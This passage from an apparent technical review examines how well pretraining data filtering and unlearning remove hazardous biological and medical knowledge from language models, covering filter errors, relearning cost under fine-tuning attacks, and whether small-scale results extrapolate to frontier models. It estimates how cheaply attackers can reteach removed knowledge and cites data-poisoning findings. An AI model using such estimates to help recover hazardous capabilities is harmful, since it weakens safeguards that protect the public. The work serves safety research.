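The slowdown can grow even when the gap in loss stays flat. For example, if a curve has α = 0.1 and the gap is always 0.5, the slowdown is (4.5/4.0)¹⁰, or about 3.2, when the unfiltered loss is 4.0, and (3.5/3.0)¹⁰, or about 4.7, when it has fallen to 3.0. Each further reduction in loss takes more compute, so the same gap corresponds to more compute in a larger model. Both studies could therefore be right, though they don't test exactly the same thing, since Glarou and Jaggi used exam answers and Rathi and Radford used running text.

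Anyone who reports a trend should therefore give the forget loss of the filtered and unfiltered models at each size as well as the slowdown. A method that Shilov and colleagues developed for another purpose would also help. They trained ordinary models on all the permitted text plus increasing, known amounts of forget text, and recorded the forget loss each time. The resulting curve can be used to convert any model's forget loss into the amount of forget text that would produce it. If a reference model's loss matched that of a model trained on 10 million tokens of virology, for example, that would be more informative about its remaining knowledge than a slowdown.

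Larger filtered models also get better at recognising the subject they were not taught. Rathi and Radford trained simple classifiers on their models' internal activity to separate medical tokens from others. The classifiers did worse on small token-filtered models than on unfiltered ones, but the difference shrank as model size increased. At 61 million parameters, the token-filtered models were poor at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. A model can evidently recognise medical text without knowing much medicine, perhaps because the words are unfamiliar.

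### Mislabelled data

Every filter makes mistakes, and Rathi and Radford tested how much they matter by flipping a random share of their classifier's labels. The classifier already disagreed with the autoencoder's labels on 11% of tokens. If a is its accuracy and r the share of labels flipped, the new error rate is

1 − a(1 − r) − r(1 − a)

so flipping 10% of labels raises the error rate from 11% to about 19%. They trained models of up to 521 million parameters at each noise level. Slowdown fell steeply with the first additional errors and then levelled off, so most of the damage comes from going from a good filter to a mediocre one.

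Random flips only roughly model real errors. A real classifier tends to miss the same kind of text repeatedly, which could leave a whole subtopic in the training data.

A poor classifier can still produce a strong filter if it removes more. Lowering the threshold for what counts as medical catches nearly all the medical text, but also a lot of other text. Rathi and Radford tried this with loss masking, again on models of up to 521 million parameters. As the models grew, aggressive filters came closer to the ideal of high medical loss and low general loss. They explain that larger models learn more from each example, so they can pick up the permitted subjects from the text that is left. The most aggressive filters still raised the loss on permitted subjects at every size. For a reference model, filtering too much is usually better than filtering too little, until the model's general weakness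 starts to account for the gap between it and the model it is compared with.

They also trained token classifiers on easier-to-produce labels for whole sentences or documents. The resulting filters were only slightly worse, although the disadvantage grew with model size. When the labels came from a much weaker model, token classifiers could outperform that model, but document classifiers did worse than it.

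In December 2025, Shilov and colleagues studied missed text more directly in their work on selective gradient masking. This method trains on all the data but reserves a small part of the network for the forget domain. Text labelled as belonging to that domain can change only the reserved parameters. The method switches those parameters off when processing text confidently labelled as permitted, and trains the network normally on unlabelled text. After training, the researchers set the reserved parameters to zero.

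The first experiments trained models of up to 64 million parameters on simple children's stories in English and Spanish. Spanish was the forget domain, and some Spanish text was deliberately left unlabelled. With ordinary filtering, the loss on Spanish dropped quickly when the filter missed even a small share of the Spanish text (1% is about 7 million tokens). With the same 1% unlabelled, gradient masking kept the Spanish loss close to that of a perfect filter, but the model's English ended up only about as good as the filtered model's was 80% of the way through training.

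The reason is that once labelled examples had established the reserved parameters as the place for Spanish, unlabelled Spanish text mostly changed those parameters too. When 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, was unlabelled, the finished model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it. Shilov and colleagues call the ratio of 965,000 to 144 million the leakage, which is 0.7% here. By definition, leakage is 100% for filtering. It fell steadily as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters.

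A more realistic test removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. One filter removed only biology articles, and a stricter one also removed articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. The stricter filter produced a higher biology loss, so the model trained with the weaker filter had learned some biology from those related articles. Gradient masking produced a higher biology loss than either filter, with a penalty equivalent to about 5% of the compute.

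Shilov and colleagues argue that larger models need more accurate filters. They cite data-poisoning research in which the number of malicious documents needed to change a model's behaviour stayed roughly constant as models grew. If missed documents work the same way, a fixed error rate becomes more dangerous with size, since the number of missed documents grows with the training data. This seems to conflict with Rathi and Radford's trend, but both could hold, because the slowdown from filtering can grow with model size even as the filtered model learns more. The analogy with poisoning is also loose, because poisoned documents are designed to teach one simple behaviour, while a subject like virology takes a lot of varied text to learn. Rathi and Radford say their trend could reverse once models can learn dangerous skills from the few examples a filter misses.

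A very bad filter has little effect to measure. In an experiment with 800-million-parameter models, Roland and colleagues left half the training data unlabelled. The filtered models reached the forget loss that the unfiltered model had after 85% of its training, which is a slowdown by a factor of less than 1.2.

### Anthropic's result at a single size

All of these series use proxy domains. The AI company Anthropic tested filtering out actual information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) describe in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. They trained matched pairs of models at one "medium" size, which they did not disclose, and drew the filtered data from a larger pool so that both models in a pair saw the same number of examples.

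Filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, each with an uncertainty of 0.4 points. Random guessing would score 25%, so the margin above chance fell from 8.7 points to 5.8, the "33% relative" reduction that Chen and colleagues report. Two thirds of the measured knowledge remained, and scores on the harmless tests did not fall significantly.

This 33% can't be compared directly with a 30-fold or 7,000-fold slowdown, so it doesn't show that filtering worked badly at Anthropic. The 33% is based on accuracy and the slowdowns on compute, and converting one to the other would require unfiltered models of other sizes. The unfiltered model also had little accuracy to lose, since both it and the filtered model scored below the 46% that always choosing the longest answer earns on the biology part of the test. The study covers only one model size, so it can't show whether the effect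 of filtering grows or shrinks with size.

Chen and colleagues found that the classifier with the best test score did not produce the better filter. They compared classifiers on documents written by an AI model, and the best was a large model prompted with a description of harmful content, with an F1 score of 0.96. It was too expensive to run on everything, so they used it only to check documents that a smaller classifier had flagged. Training on data filtered this way slightly increased the model's score on the harmful questions, while filtering with the smaller classifier alone (F1 of 0.94) reduced it. Chen and colleagues suspect this happened because real web documents differ too much from the AI-written ones.

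Rathi and Radford, by contrast, found that classifiers with better scores generally made better filters. They tested the classifiers on real documents from the training corpus and set each one to remove exactly 20% of tokens, so that none could look better by removing more. They trained models of up to 521 million parameters on each filtered corpus. A developer can run the same check at the small end of a series before paying to train the large models.

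## Measuring how relearning cost changes with model size

Relearning cost is the amount of fine-tuning on forget-domain text that a filtered model needs to reach the unfiltered model's level. The comparisons so far measure what filtered models lack before any such fine-tuning. Four studies report relearning costs from about 100,000 to about a billion tokens, for filtered models with between 8 million and 6.9 billion parameters. The studies seem to disagree about whether larger models are harder or easier to reteach.

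### How the measurement works

The finishing line is the unfiltered model's loss on held-out text from the forget domain, L_u. It stays fixed because the unfiltered model gets no fine-tuning. If L_f(t) is the filtered model's loss after t tokens of fine-tuning on other text from the domain, the relearning cost is

T = the smallest t for which L_f(t) ≤ L_u

A test score can replace the loss, and the filtered model then has to score at least as high as its twin. Dividing an unlearned model's T by the reference model's T shows how close unlearning came to fully removing the knowledge.

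Even the fastest run at the best settings gives only an upper limit for T, because a more skilled attacker might need less text.

Researchers report T in tokens, in compute, or as a share of the pretraining tokens. These measures can move in different directions as models grow, so whether larger models appear easier or harder to reteach can depend on the unit. Glarou and Jaggi found that their document-filtered model needed 0.13 million tokens at 113 million parameters and 0.10 million at 1.03 billion, a drop of about a quarter. The share of pretraining tokens fell by a factor of twelve, because the larger model had also trained on nine times as much text. The compute rose sevenfold, because each token takes more operations in a larger model.

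### The results side by side

Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their filtered medical models on PubMed research papers and used the loss on other PubMed papers to judge when a model had recovered. Larger models needed a smaller share of pretraining compute to recover, whichever filter was used. The paper's text gives ratios between methods but no token counts. Glarou and Jaggi followed the same procedure with four model sizes.

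Maiwald and colleagues worked with protein models, which learn to predict hidden amino acids (the building blocks of proteins) from the rest of the sequence. Their widest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, 4.8% of the sequences. They then fine-tuned the filtered models on the viral proteins for up to 1.3 billion tokens (one token per amino acid).

In their attacks with biology papers, O'Brien and colleagues used scores on WMDP-Bio instead of loss. Each run lasted about 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. For each model, two of the four runs trained all the parameters, and the other two trained only small added matrices.

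| Study | Parameters | Tokens needed | Share of pretraining tokens | Compute (FLOPs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glarou and Jaggi, document filter | 113 million | 0.13 million | 0.006% | 9 × 10¹³ |
| Glarou and Jaggi, document filter | 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 0.0005% | 6 × 10¹⁴ |
| Maiwald and colleagues, widest filter | 150 million | 260–390 million | 0.08–0.12% | 2.9–4.4 × 10¹⁷ |
| Maiwald and colleagues, widest filter | 650 million | 0.92–1.05 billion | 0.29–0.33% | 4.1–4.6 × 10¹⁸ |
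| Maiwald and colleagues, widest filter | 3 billion | 0.79–1.31 billion | 0.25–0.42% | 1.4–2.4 × 10¹⁹ |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | No recovery point given; tested to 305 million | Tested to 0.055% | Tested to 1.3 × 10¹⁹ |

The protein figures are ranges because Maiwald and colleagues scored most models only every 500 steps, and the 3-billion-parameter model at four points. They report compute, which the table converts to tokens. The figures are for proteins from phages (viruses that infect bacteria) and unclassified viruses, which took the longest to recover. The two smallest protein models, with 8 and 35 million parameters, had caught up by the first check, after 131 million tokens.

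The safest reading of the 305 million tokens in the last row is that it was the largest budget tested, because two papers describe the result differently. O'Brien and colleagues write that their filtered models resisted fine-tuning for the whole 305 million tokens, which suggests that the models had not fully recovered by the end. That would make the figure a minimum for T. Maiwald and colleagues cite the same experiment as showing that recovery takes up to 305 million tokens, which would make it a maximum.

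All of these amounts of training cost little. Recovering the largest protein model took 12 to 20 hours on one H100, or $47 to $79 at the $4 an hour that Maiwald and colleagues assume. They estimate that one of the 305-million-token runs cost about $50. Training the 1.03-billion-parameter medical model on 0.10 million tokens takes a second or two.

None of this includes the cost of the fine-tuning data. O'Brien and colleagues argue that an attacker able to run 100 steps could easily run thousands, so good data may be the main obstacle. The WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and they are only a harmless stand-in. Most viral protein sequences are already public, so data would be much less of an obstacle for relearning them.

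### Why the share falls in one study and rises in another

Maiwald and colleagues found that the share of pretraining tokens needed for recovery rose with model size, and they note that this contradicts Rathi and Radford. The contradiction comes mostly from differences in how long each group pretrained its models.

Suppose the tokens needed for recovery grow with the number of parameters P as

T ∝ P^a

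Rathi and Radford used compute-optimal training, so their pretraining tokens grew in proportion to P and the share T/D scales as P^(a − 1). Maiwald and colleagues trained every model on the same 315 billion tokens, so their share scales as P^a. If a is between 0 and 1, the share falls with model size in the first design and rises in the second, even though T scales as P^a in both.

The protein results fit this range. Between 150 and 650 million parameters, the tokens needed rose by a factor of 2.3 to 4, so a is roughly 0.6 to 0.95. Between 650 million and 3 billion, the token ranges for the two models overlap, so the number needed may not have risen. Compute clearly rose, but each token takes about four times as many operations in the larger model.

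This means that the opposite trends in share are not evidence of a real difference between language and protein models. It doesn't show that the two studies agree, though, because compute-optimal training would also have changed how much the protein models knew.

A fixed fine-tuning budget causes a related problem. Roland and colleagues fine-tuned every model, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, on about 0.5 million tokens of forget-domain text and measured how much of the lost ability came back. With compute-optimal training, that budget is about 0.05% of pretraining tokens for the smallest model and 0.0005% for the largest. This is a fair test of an attacker with little text, but it can't show how much text full recovery would take. Roland and colleagues say larger budgets should partly restore the ability even in filtered models.

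### What counts as recovery

A medical model recovered in 0.10 million tokens, while a protein model of similar size took about a billion. Their different pretraining lengths can't explain this difference. The performance level each model had to reach to count as recovered explains more of it.

Filtering had raised the loss on PubMed papers by only 0.23 at 521 million parameters and 0.21 at 1.03 billion. The filtered models closed this gap in about three fine-tuning steps of 40,960 tokens each, which is too little text to learn much medicine from. A model trained on web pages has seen few journal articles, so the first steps probably teach it mostly the headings, citations and statistical phrases that such articles use. The unfiltered model would improve in the same way, but the filtered models only have to match its loss before fine-tuning.

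Glarou and Jaggi tested this by giving each model medical questions when its PubMed loss matched the unfiltered model's. They compared filtering with the unlearning method RMU and with their own method, suppression, which is described below. The table shows how much higher each model's answer loss was than the unfiltered model's at 521 million parameters.

| Method | PubMed tokens needed | Answer loss before fine-tuning | Answer loss when PubMed loss matches |
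|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.12 million | +1.37 | +1.54 |
| Token filtering | 0.18 million | +2.64 | +2.34 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.16 million | +5.35 | +1.63 |
| Document filtering with suppression | 1.58 million | +5.33 | +2.32 |

The document-filtered model had "recovered" on PubMed text, but it was no better at answering medical questions than before. This suggests that it takes 0.12 million tokens for the model to adapt to medical papers, and an unknown number more for it to relearn medicine.

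The protein models, by contrast, recovered their ability to predict the effects of mutations before their loss recovered. At 3 billion parameters, this ability took 260 to 390 million tokens to recover, while the loss on the slowest group of proteins took 790 million or more. Maiwald and colleagues then trained the recovered model and the unfiltered one on laboratory measurements of mutations. On viral proteins held out from that training, the two models' correlations with the measured effects were within 0.001 of each other, so matching the loss seems to have restored real ability. One reason may be that the models were fine-tuned on the withheld proteins themselves, in the same format as the pretraining data, so they had no new style to learn.

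Recovering WMDP-Bio accuracy is harder than recovering PubMed loss because answering WMDP-Bio questions requires particular facts. This is probably the main reason the 6.9-billion-parameter models took so much longer to relearn than the medical models. But the filtered model starts only a few standard errors behind on the robust multiple-choice questions, so it would be hard to tell exactly when it had recovered.

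An evaluator can make the loss a better measure by fine-tuning the unfiltered twin on the same text and comparing the two models after equal numbers of tokens. Another option is to train both models briefly on journal papers about an unrelated subject, such as physics, before the test. This would reduce the effect of unfamiliar formatting, so more of the remaining gap would come from differences in medical knowledge. Either way, the evaluator should test the models' answers as well as measure the loss.

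### How much a model has to relearn

A filtered model can recover quickly just because filtering had little effect on it. Removing viral proteins from the training data, but not their relatives, raised the loss on viral proteins by 0.006 for the smallest protein model and by 0.173 for the largest. The filter had no detectable effect on mutation prediction in models with fewer than 650 million parameters. The low relearning cost of the smallest models is therefore not evidence that they are easy to reteach, because they had almost nothing to relearn.

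Maiwald and colleagues had expected larger models to need fewer tokens to recover, but they needed more. Larger models improved more with each step of fine-tuning, but they started so much further behind that they still took longer to catch up. In the medical models of Glarou and Jaggi, the PubMed gap and the number of tokens needed to recover were both about the same at 521 million and 1.03 billion parameters. The two results are consistent if models with a larger initial gap tend to need more tokens to relearn.

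Within one model, though, a larger gap can take less compute to close. At 650 million parameters, most of the damage was to proteins from human-infecting viruses, above all retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. With the narrower filter, the loss on that group rose by 0.36, compared with 0.03 for phages and unclassified viruses. But after the widest filter, the human-infecting group had recovered by the first check, at no more than 0.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, while the phage group needed 4.1 to 4.6 × 10¹⁸. Proteins from dangerous pathogens on official control lists needed 1.2 to 1.7 × 10¹⁸.

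This may be because phages are extremely diverse, whereas a model can learn a lot about one family from a modest number of similar sequences. The fine-tuning set also contained only the 435,000 viral sequences out of the about 2.4 million that the widest filter had removed, so it lacked the non-viral relatives of viral proteins. Phages share many genes with the bacteria they infect, so the missing relatives may have mattered most for phages.

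So for a language model, a single relearning cost for "biology" or "medicine" can hide large differences between topics. An evaluator who reports only the average loss could conclude that the model has recovered when it still lacks a narrow, important topic, or that it hasn't recovered when it has already relearned that topic. In this one protein model, the choice of test proteins changed the measured relearning cost at least sevenfold.

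Relearning cost also depends on how strict the filter is. At every size Glarou and Jaggi tested, it was higher after token filtering than after document filtering, by a factor that grew from 1.26 at 113 million parameters to 2.16 at 1.03 billion. Part of the last increase comes from their filtering more tokens at the largest size. The ratios that Rathi and Radford give imply a factor of nearly nine at 1.8 billion parameters. The two groups used different optimisers and cut-offs, so the difference between two and nine doesn't measure the effect of size, but both found that models are harder to reteach after stricter filtering.

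Breadth alone can't explain the large differences between studies. Medicine was the broadest domain, at roughly a fifth of the training text, yet the document-filtered medical models recovered fastest. If the studies had used the same threshold for recovery, one would expect those models to recover slowest.

### Chance and coarse counts

In Glarou and Jaggi's results, document-filtered models needed 0.13, 0.12, 0.12 and 0.10 million tokens for relearning, from the smallest model to the largest. These figures differ by less than the number of tokens in one fine-tuning step, so they are better evidence that the number needed stays about the same as models grow than that it falls.

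The optimiser, the algorithm that turns errors into parameter changes, had a larger effect than model size. The main models used Muon for most of their parameters. When Glarou and Jaggi pretrained and fine-tuned the 113-million-parameter model with the older AdamW instead, the filtered version needed 0.27 million tokens, twice as many as with Muon. Token counts from studies with different optimisers can therefore differ by a factor of two even if everything else matches.

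Chance in pretraining also affects the result, because Maiwald and colleagues, like Glarou and Jaggi, pretrained only one model for each combination of size and filter. The filtered model has to match the unfiltered model's loss, so random variation in the unfiltered model's training changes how much fine-tuning is needed. If another run of the unfiltered 1.03-billion-parameter model had reached a PubMed loss 0.02 lower, the filtered model's loss would have had to fall a tenth further. That would probably have taken more than a tenth more fine-tuning, because loss falls more slowly as fine-tuning goes on.

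The remedy takes little compute at these sizes. Smaller fine-tuning batches would give finer counts, and several pretrained pairs would show how much T varies by chance. A trend across sizes is convincing only if it is clearly larger than that variation.

### Whether the gap between unlearning and filtering widens

Rathi and Radford applied RMU to models that had learned medicine, then fine-tuned them in the same way as the filtered models. The share of pretraining needed for recovery fell as models grew for every method, but it fell fastest for RMU. At 1.8 billion parameters, models needed 1.5 times as many tokens to recover from document filtering as from RMU, 3 times as many to recover from loss masking, and 13 times as many to recover from token removal.

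Before fine-tuning, RMU had looked like the strongest method because it raised the loss on medical text to 10.73, about three times that of the token-removal model. A model that gave equal probability to all of the roughly 100,000 tokens in the vocabulary would have a loss of about 11.5. RMU had therefore made the model's predictions on medical text almost as bad as random guessing, and much worse than ignorance of medicine alone would make them. Most of this damage disappeared within a couple of fine-tuning steps, whereas the filtered models improved gradually.

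The RMU model needed two thirds as many tokens as the document-filtered model, which an evaluator might call a near match, but only a thirteenth as many as the token-removal model. Most of this difference comes from how strictly each reference model's training data was filtered. An unlearning claim should therefore name the filter, and a claim that a model nearly matches a document-filtered reference is weak.

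It is less certain that the gap between unlearning and filtering keeps growing, because Rathi and Radford used the same RMU settings at every size. Glarou and Jaggi point out that internal activity differs in strength between models, so the same setting can be a different intervention in each. When they tuned RMU separately for each size, the best weight on preserving permitted knowledge fell from 125 in their smallest model to 1 in their largest. Some of the decline in RMU that Rathi and Radford found may therefore come from settings that suited the larger models less well. Repeating the comparison with RMU tuned at each size would show how much.

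Glarou and Jaggi applied RMU only to filtered models. Relearning then took 1.34 to 1.47 times as many tokens as with document filtering alone, with little change across model sizes. These ratios measure how much protection RMU adds to filtering, not whether it removes acquired knowledge, so they don't contradict a widening gap.

It added only 0.04 to 0.05 million tokens, about one fine-tuning step. The table of answer losses also fits this account. After the PubMed loss had recovered, the RMU model's answer loss had dropped from 5.35 above the unfiltered model's to 1.63 above it, close to the gap of 1.54 for the model with filtering alone. Fine-tuning had undone RMU but left the effect of the filter in place.

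Results from 6.9-billion-parameter models give some indirect support for a wide gap at larger sizes. O'Brien and colleagues found their filtered models more than ten times as resistant to fine-tuning as models treated with circuit breaking. At 1.8 billion parameters, document filtering beat RMU by only a factor of 1.5. But the two results can't establish a trend with size, because they differ in the unlearning method, the domain and the point at which relearning counts as complete.

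The best-supported conclusion is that unlearning was easier to undo than filtering in both direct comparisons, and that the gap widened with model size in the one study that tested several sizes. It is plausible that the gap widens with size, but how fast is unknown.

### Models that relearn more slowly than the reference

Glarou and Jaggi's own method, DETER, complicates the use of relearning cost as a measure of knowledge. After every 50 ordinary training steps, it takes one step of gradient ascent on the most medical of the documents that their filter removed, using them as negative examples. These extra steps add about 2% to the training compute.

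With this suppression, the models needed 0.39, 0.47, 1.58 and 2.09 million PubMed tokens to recover, in order of size. At 1.03 billion parameters, that is 20 times as many as with filtering alone, and the general loss was only 0.01 higher than the unfiltered model's. Spreading the suppression through pretraining was essential. At 521 million parameters, recovery then took 13.5 times as many tokens as with filtering alone, compared with only 1.06 times when gradient ascent on the same documents was applied to the finished filtered model.

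The protection is still slight in absolute terms, since 2.09 million tokens are 0.01% of the larger model's pretraining. The more important result for a reference model is that two models trained on the same filtered text can differ twentyfold in relearning cost. The suppressed model had seen medical documents that the other had not, yet it learned more slowly when trained on more of them. So relearning cost depends on how easily a network can change as well as on what it knows. A filtered model's relearning cost is therefore not an upper limit, and an unlearned model that matches it may be hard to train for reasons other than missing knowledge.

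The initial loss is also a poor guide to how much fine-tuning a model needs to relearn. In one experiment with 113-million-parameter models, Glarou and Jaggi let suppression and ordinary training share the optimiser's running averages of past updates, and the finished model's PubMed loss was 11 higher than the unfiltered model's. With separate averages, it was only about 0.5 higher. But both models needed about the same amount of fine-tuning, 1.62 and 1.66 times as much as filtering alone. Most of the extra loss disappeared in the first few steps of fine-tuning.

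If an unlearned model relearns as slowly as the reference, the evaluator should therefore also fine-tune both models on a subject neither has seen, to check whether the unlearned model is slow to learn in general. If it is slow only on the forget domain, the method may still have made that domain specifically hard to learn. Ruling this out would require other evidence, such as the tests with unrelated facts that Deeb and Roger used.

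### What this means for unlearning claims from small models

If unlearning becomes less effective relative to filtering as models grow, a comparison made only at small scale will make unlearning look better than it would at larger scale. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an unlearned model needs 80% as many tokens as the reference model to relearn the material at 100 million parameters, but only 30% as many at 2 billion. Researchers who tested only the smaller pair would conclude that unlearning comes close to never having learned the material, even though the larger unlearned model probably still has much of the knowledge.

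Small models can make unlearning look more effective than it is, even without such a trend. If the reference learns the hazardous knowledge in three fine-tuning steps, an unlearned model that kept all of that knowledge still needs at least one step, so its relearning time can't fall below a third of the reference's. A method that only hides knowledge would then look passable. Against a reference that needs 1,000 steps, the same method could score as low as a thousandth. The test is therefore useful only if the reference takes many steps to learn the knowledge, just as a benchmark is useful only if the unfiltered model scores well on it.

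A group that makes a claim about unlearning can deal with both problems by testing pairs at three or more sizes and retuning the unlearning method at each. For every size, it should report the initial gap, the number of tokens each model needed, the spacing of the measurements, and the unlearned model's token count as a fraction of the reference's. If that fraction falls as the models grow, the group should quote the figure from the largest pair along with the trend. If the fraction stays level across a tenfold range of sizes and the reference takes hundreds of steps to recover, the claim is much stronger.

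## Judging whether a small-scale result holds for a frontier model

Suppose a group finds that an unlearning method comes close to filtering in models with 1 billion parameters. To apply this result to a frontier model, it needs four more premises:

1. The filter, the unlearning method and the fine-tuning work the same way in the large model as in the small ones.
2. Any trend across the small models continues up to the size of the large one.
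3. The proxy domain behaves like the hazardous one.
4. Results from base models still hold after instruction tuning and reinforcement learning.

The conclusion depends on all four premises being true. If each independently had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true would be only 41%.

### How far the result has to reach

Among published pairs of known size, the largest one filtered for a hazardous subject is still O'Brien and colleagues' 6.9-billion-parameter pair. One other pair has more parameters, at 13 billion per model. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a model trained only on text from before 1931, and the model page, talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, also offers a modern twin with the same architecture and training compute. But the pre-1931 model was trained on only 260 billion tokens, so the pair used slightly less compute per model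 than O'Brien and colleagues' pair. The pre-1931 model also lacks everything written since 1930, and hazardous knowledge is a tiny part of that.

The table compares the largest models in several studies with a frontier run of 10²⁶ FLOPs.

| Largest pair in the study | Compute per model (FLOPs) | Orders of magnitude below 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues, 6.9B | 2.3 × 10²² | 3.6 |
| talkie-lm, 13B | 2.0 × 10²² | 3.7 |
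| Roland and colleagues, 5B | 3.0 × 10²¹ | 4.5 |
| Rathi and Radford, 1.8B | 3.9 × 10²⁰ | 5.4 |
| Glarou and Jaggi, 1.03B | 1.3 × 10²⁰ | 5.9 |

Even the largest pair used about 1/4,400 of the compute of such a run. For a frontier run of 10²⁷ FLOPs, every distance in the table grows by one.

The two pairs at the top each come from a single model size, so they can't show a trend. Roland and colleagues have the longest series, which spans four orders of magnitude in compute. Their trend would have to continue for another 4.5 to reach the frontier. Rathi and Radford's models span 2.9 orders of magnitude, and their trend would have to continue for another 5.4.

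### What small runs predict well

Commercial developers often choose pretraining data by training small models on each candidate dataset, and several groups have tested how well this works. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained 1,050 models on 25 datasets, at 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three seeds each. For every pair of datasets, they checked whether the one that did better at a small size also did better at 1 billion parameters. At 150 million parameters, it did in about 80% of comparisons, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They also tried eight ways of extrapolating from several small sizes with a fitted curve, but none was more accurate than comparing models at a single small size with the same compute.

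Magnusson and colleagues distinguish decision accuracy, the share of comparisons in which the predicted winner wins, from prediction error, the distance between predicted and actual scores. Either can be good while the other is bad. Suppose small runs predict scores of 40 and 30 for two methods, and the large models score 60 and 35. The decision is right, though one prediction is off by 20 points. If the predictions are instead 51 and 50 and the actual scores are 50 and 51, each prediction is off by one point but the decision is wrong.

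A small-scale result is better evidence about which method wins than about the margin. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, relearning took 13 times as many tokens after token removal as after the unlearning method RMU. Token removal will probably stay ahead in a somewhat larger model, but the factor could differ. The same study's factor of 1.5 between document filtering and RMU is weaker evidence even for the ranking, because a modest change in settings or random seeds could reverse it.

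The 80% figure also comes from a fairly small increase in scale. DataDecide's 1-billion-parameter models used about 44 times the compute of its 150-million-parameter models. A 10²⁶-FLOP run would use roughly 4,400 times the compute of either model in the 6.9-billion-parameter pair.

### Where small runs mislead

Some rankings of training data reverse within the range of model sizes that researchers can test. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, compared raw web text with five versions of it made by ordinary quality filters, which removed between half and 98% of the text. At 15 million parameters, models trained on four of the five filtered versions did better than the one trained on raw text, and longer training seemed unlikely to change this. From 330 million parameters up, models trained on raw text did better than those trained on any filtered version,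 provided they trained for long enough. A filter for hazardous knowledge removes much less text, so the same reversal in general ability is unlikely, but a researcher who had tested only the smallest models would have seen no sign that the ranking would change in larger ones.

*The Magic Correlations* (2026) reports that the effect of a training dataset reversed with model size on one task but not on another. Training on FineWeb-Edu, the educational web text that Rathi and Radford used, helped a 240-million-parameter model judge whether one sentence follows from another. At 1 billion parameters, it lowered accuracy on the same task by 4.4 points compared with another web dataset. On science questions, it helped at both sizes, by 2.1 and 2.5 points. This is mildly encouraging for reference models, since most of the knowledge at issue is scientific, but two sizes are weak evidence of a trend.

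Training settings can also reverse a ranking of datasets. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, found that a slight increase in the learning rate changed which of two versions of a dataset looked better in a 125-million-parameter model. They recommend training the small models with a very low learning rate. Across 23 datasets, this raised the rank correlation between the small models and tuned 1-billion-parameter models above 0.95. This method could help a developer choose between filters, but it is less suitable for building a reference model, because a model trained at such a low rate would probably learn too little about the forget domain to show what filtering removes.

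A matched pair uses the same settings for both models, and those settings may suit one dataset better than the other. This hardly matters for a large gap on the forget domain, but it could easily produce a difference of a few hundredths in general loss. It is also a reason to distrust the smallest models in a series, because fewer settings work well for them. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, trained models with many random combinations of settings. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. They could not reliably fit a scaling trend with 4 or 16 combinations per size, but they got an accurate one with 256.

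Curves fitted to different samples of 128 training runs agreed near the data but diverged further out. The curves include a term for the lowest loss that any amount of training could reach, and estimates of this term varied widely between samples. In a comparison of two architectures, the predicted winner at large scale depended on whether both were assumed to have the same lowest loss.

Lourie and colleagues also limit their advice to changes in the model. Models trained on the same data that have the same loss tend to have the same abilities, so researchers can compare architectures by loss alone. This does not hold when the training data differ, as they do in a matched pair. A filtered model and a smaller unfiltered one can therefore have the same loss on medical text without being equally good at medicine. Effective compute slowdown is based on such comparisons of loss, so a claim about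 ability also needs results from test questions.

Test accuracy is even harder to extrapolate than loss. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. On the others, scores jumped suddenly, got worse, rose and fell, or showed no clear pattern. Measuring the loss on different text could even change which of two training datasets looked better. An evaluator should therefore fix the test text and questions before training the series, and extrapolate the loss or the probability of the right answer rather than accuracy.

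### Learning from what the filter missed

Rathi and Radford warn of "U-shaped" scaling, in which filtering gets more effective as models grow, then less effective past some size. A sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few samples the filter misses. They call for experiments beyond 7 billion parameters, since no existing series would show a reversal at a larger size.

Such a turn is plausible because, as noted earlier, the amount of missed text grows with the training data. Let D be the number of training tokens, f the share that belongs to the forget domain and m the share of those that the filter misses. The model then sees

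leaked tokens = m × f × D

If f and m are both 1%, 2 million tokens leak into a run on 20 billion tokens, and 1.5 billion leak into a run on 15 trillion. The larger leak is about five times as much text as O'Brien and colleagues used in their longest fine-tuning attacks. Leaked text probably teaches the model less per token than concentrated fine-tuning, because it is scattered through pretraining and may be repetitive.

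Let K be the number of such tokens that a model must see to learn the dangerous skill. Filtering fails once the leak, m × f × D, exceeds K. With a fixed miss rate, this eventually happens unless K grows as fast as the training data. Larger models usually learn more from each example, which suggests that K falls as models grow. To hold the leak constant, a developer has to halve the miss rate each time the training data double.

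Mohri and colleagues found some evidence that larger models learn more from poor text. They added web documents with the words in random order to the training data. This hurt a 15-million-parameter model at every amount they tried. Most amounts improved a 330-million-parameter model that was trained for long enough, even though the shuffled documents showed only which words appear together. The models made many passes through a small dataset, so the result may not carry over to a normal training run. Still, it weakens the assumption that a large model would learn little from fragments of virology in otherwise permitted documents.

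The best reply is that developers can improve the filter as they scale up. Filtering takes a smaller share of the compute for larger models, so a frontier developer could use a much better classifier than an academic group could. But Rathi and Radford point out that the AI models that labelled their training data were far more capable than the models they trained, and a frontier developer has no stronger model to do the labelling. This seems a moderate problem, because recognising text about virology takes less skill than practising virology. Text that teaches a dangerous skill without looking like it belongs to the domain is a harder problem. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) say in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that it is unclear whether larger models need more extensive filtering.

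A developer can estimate in advance the model size at which its filter's leak becomes too large. Training models of several sizes with known doses of forget-domain text would show how fast K falls as models grow. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models is a poor warning sign because it can widen while both improve.

### Reasoning, context and missing abilities

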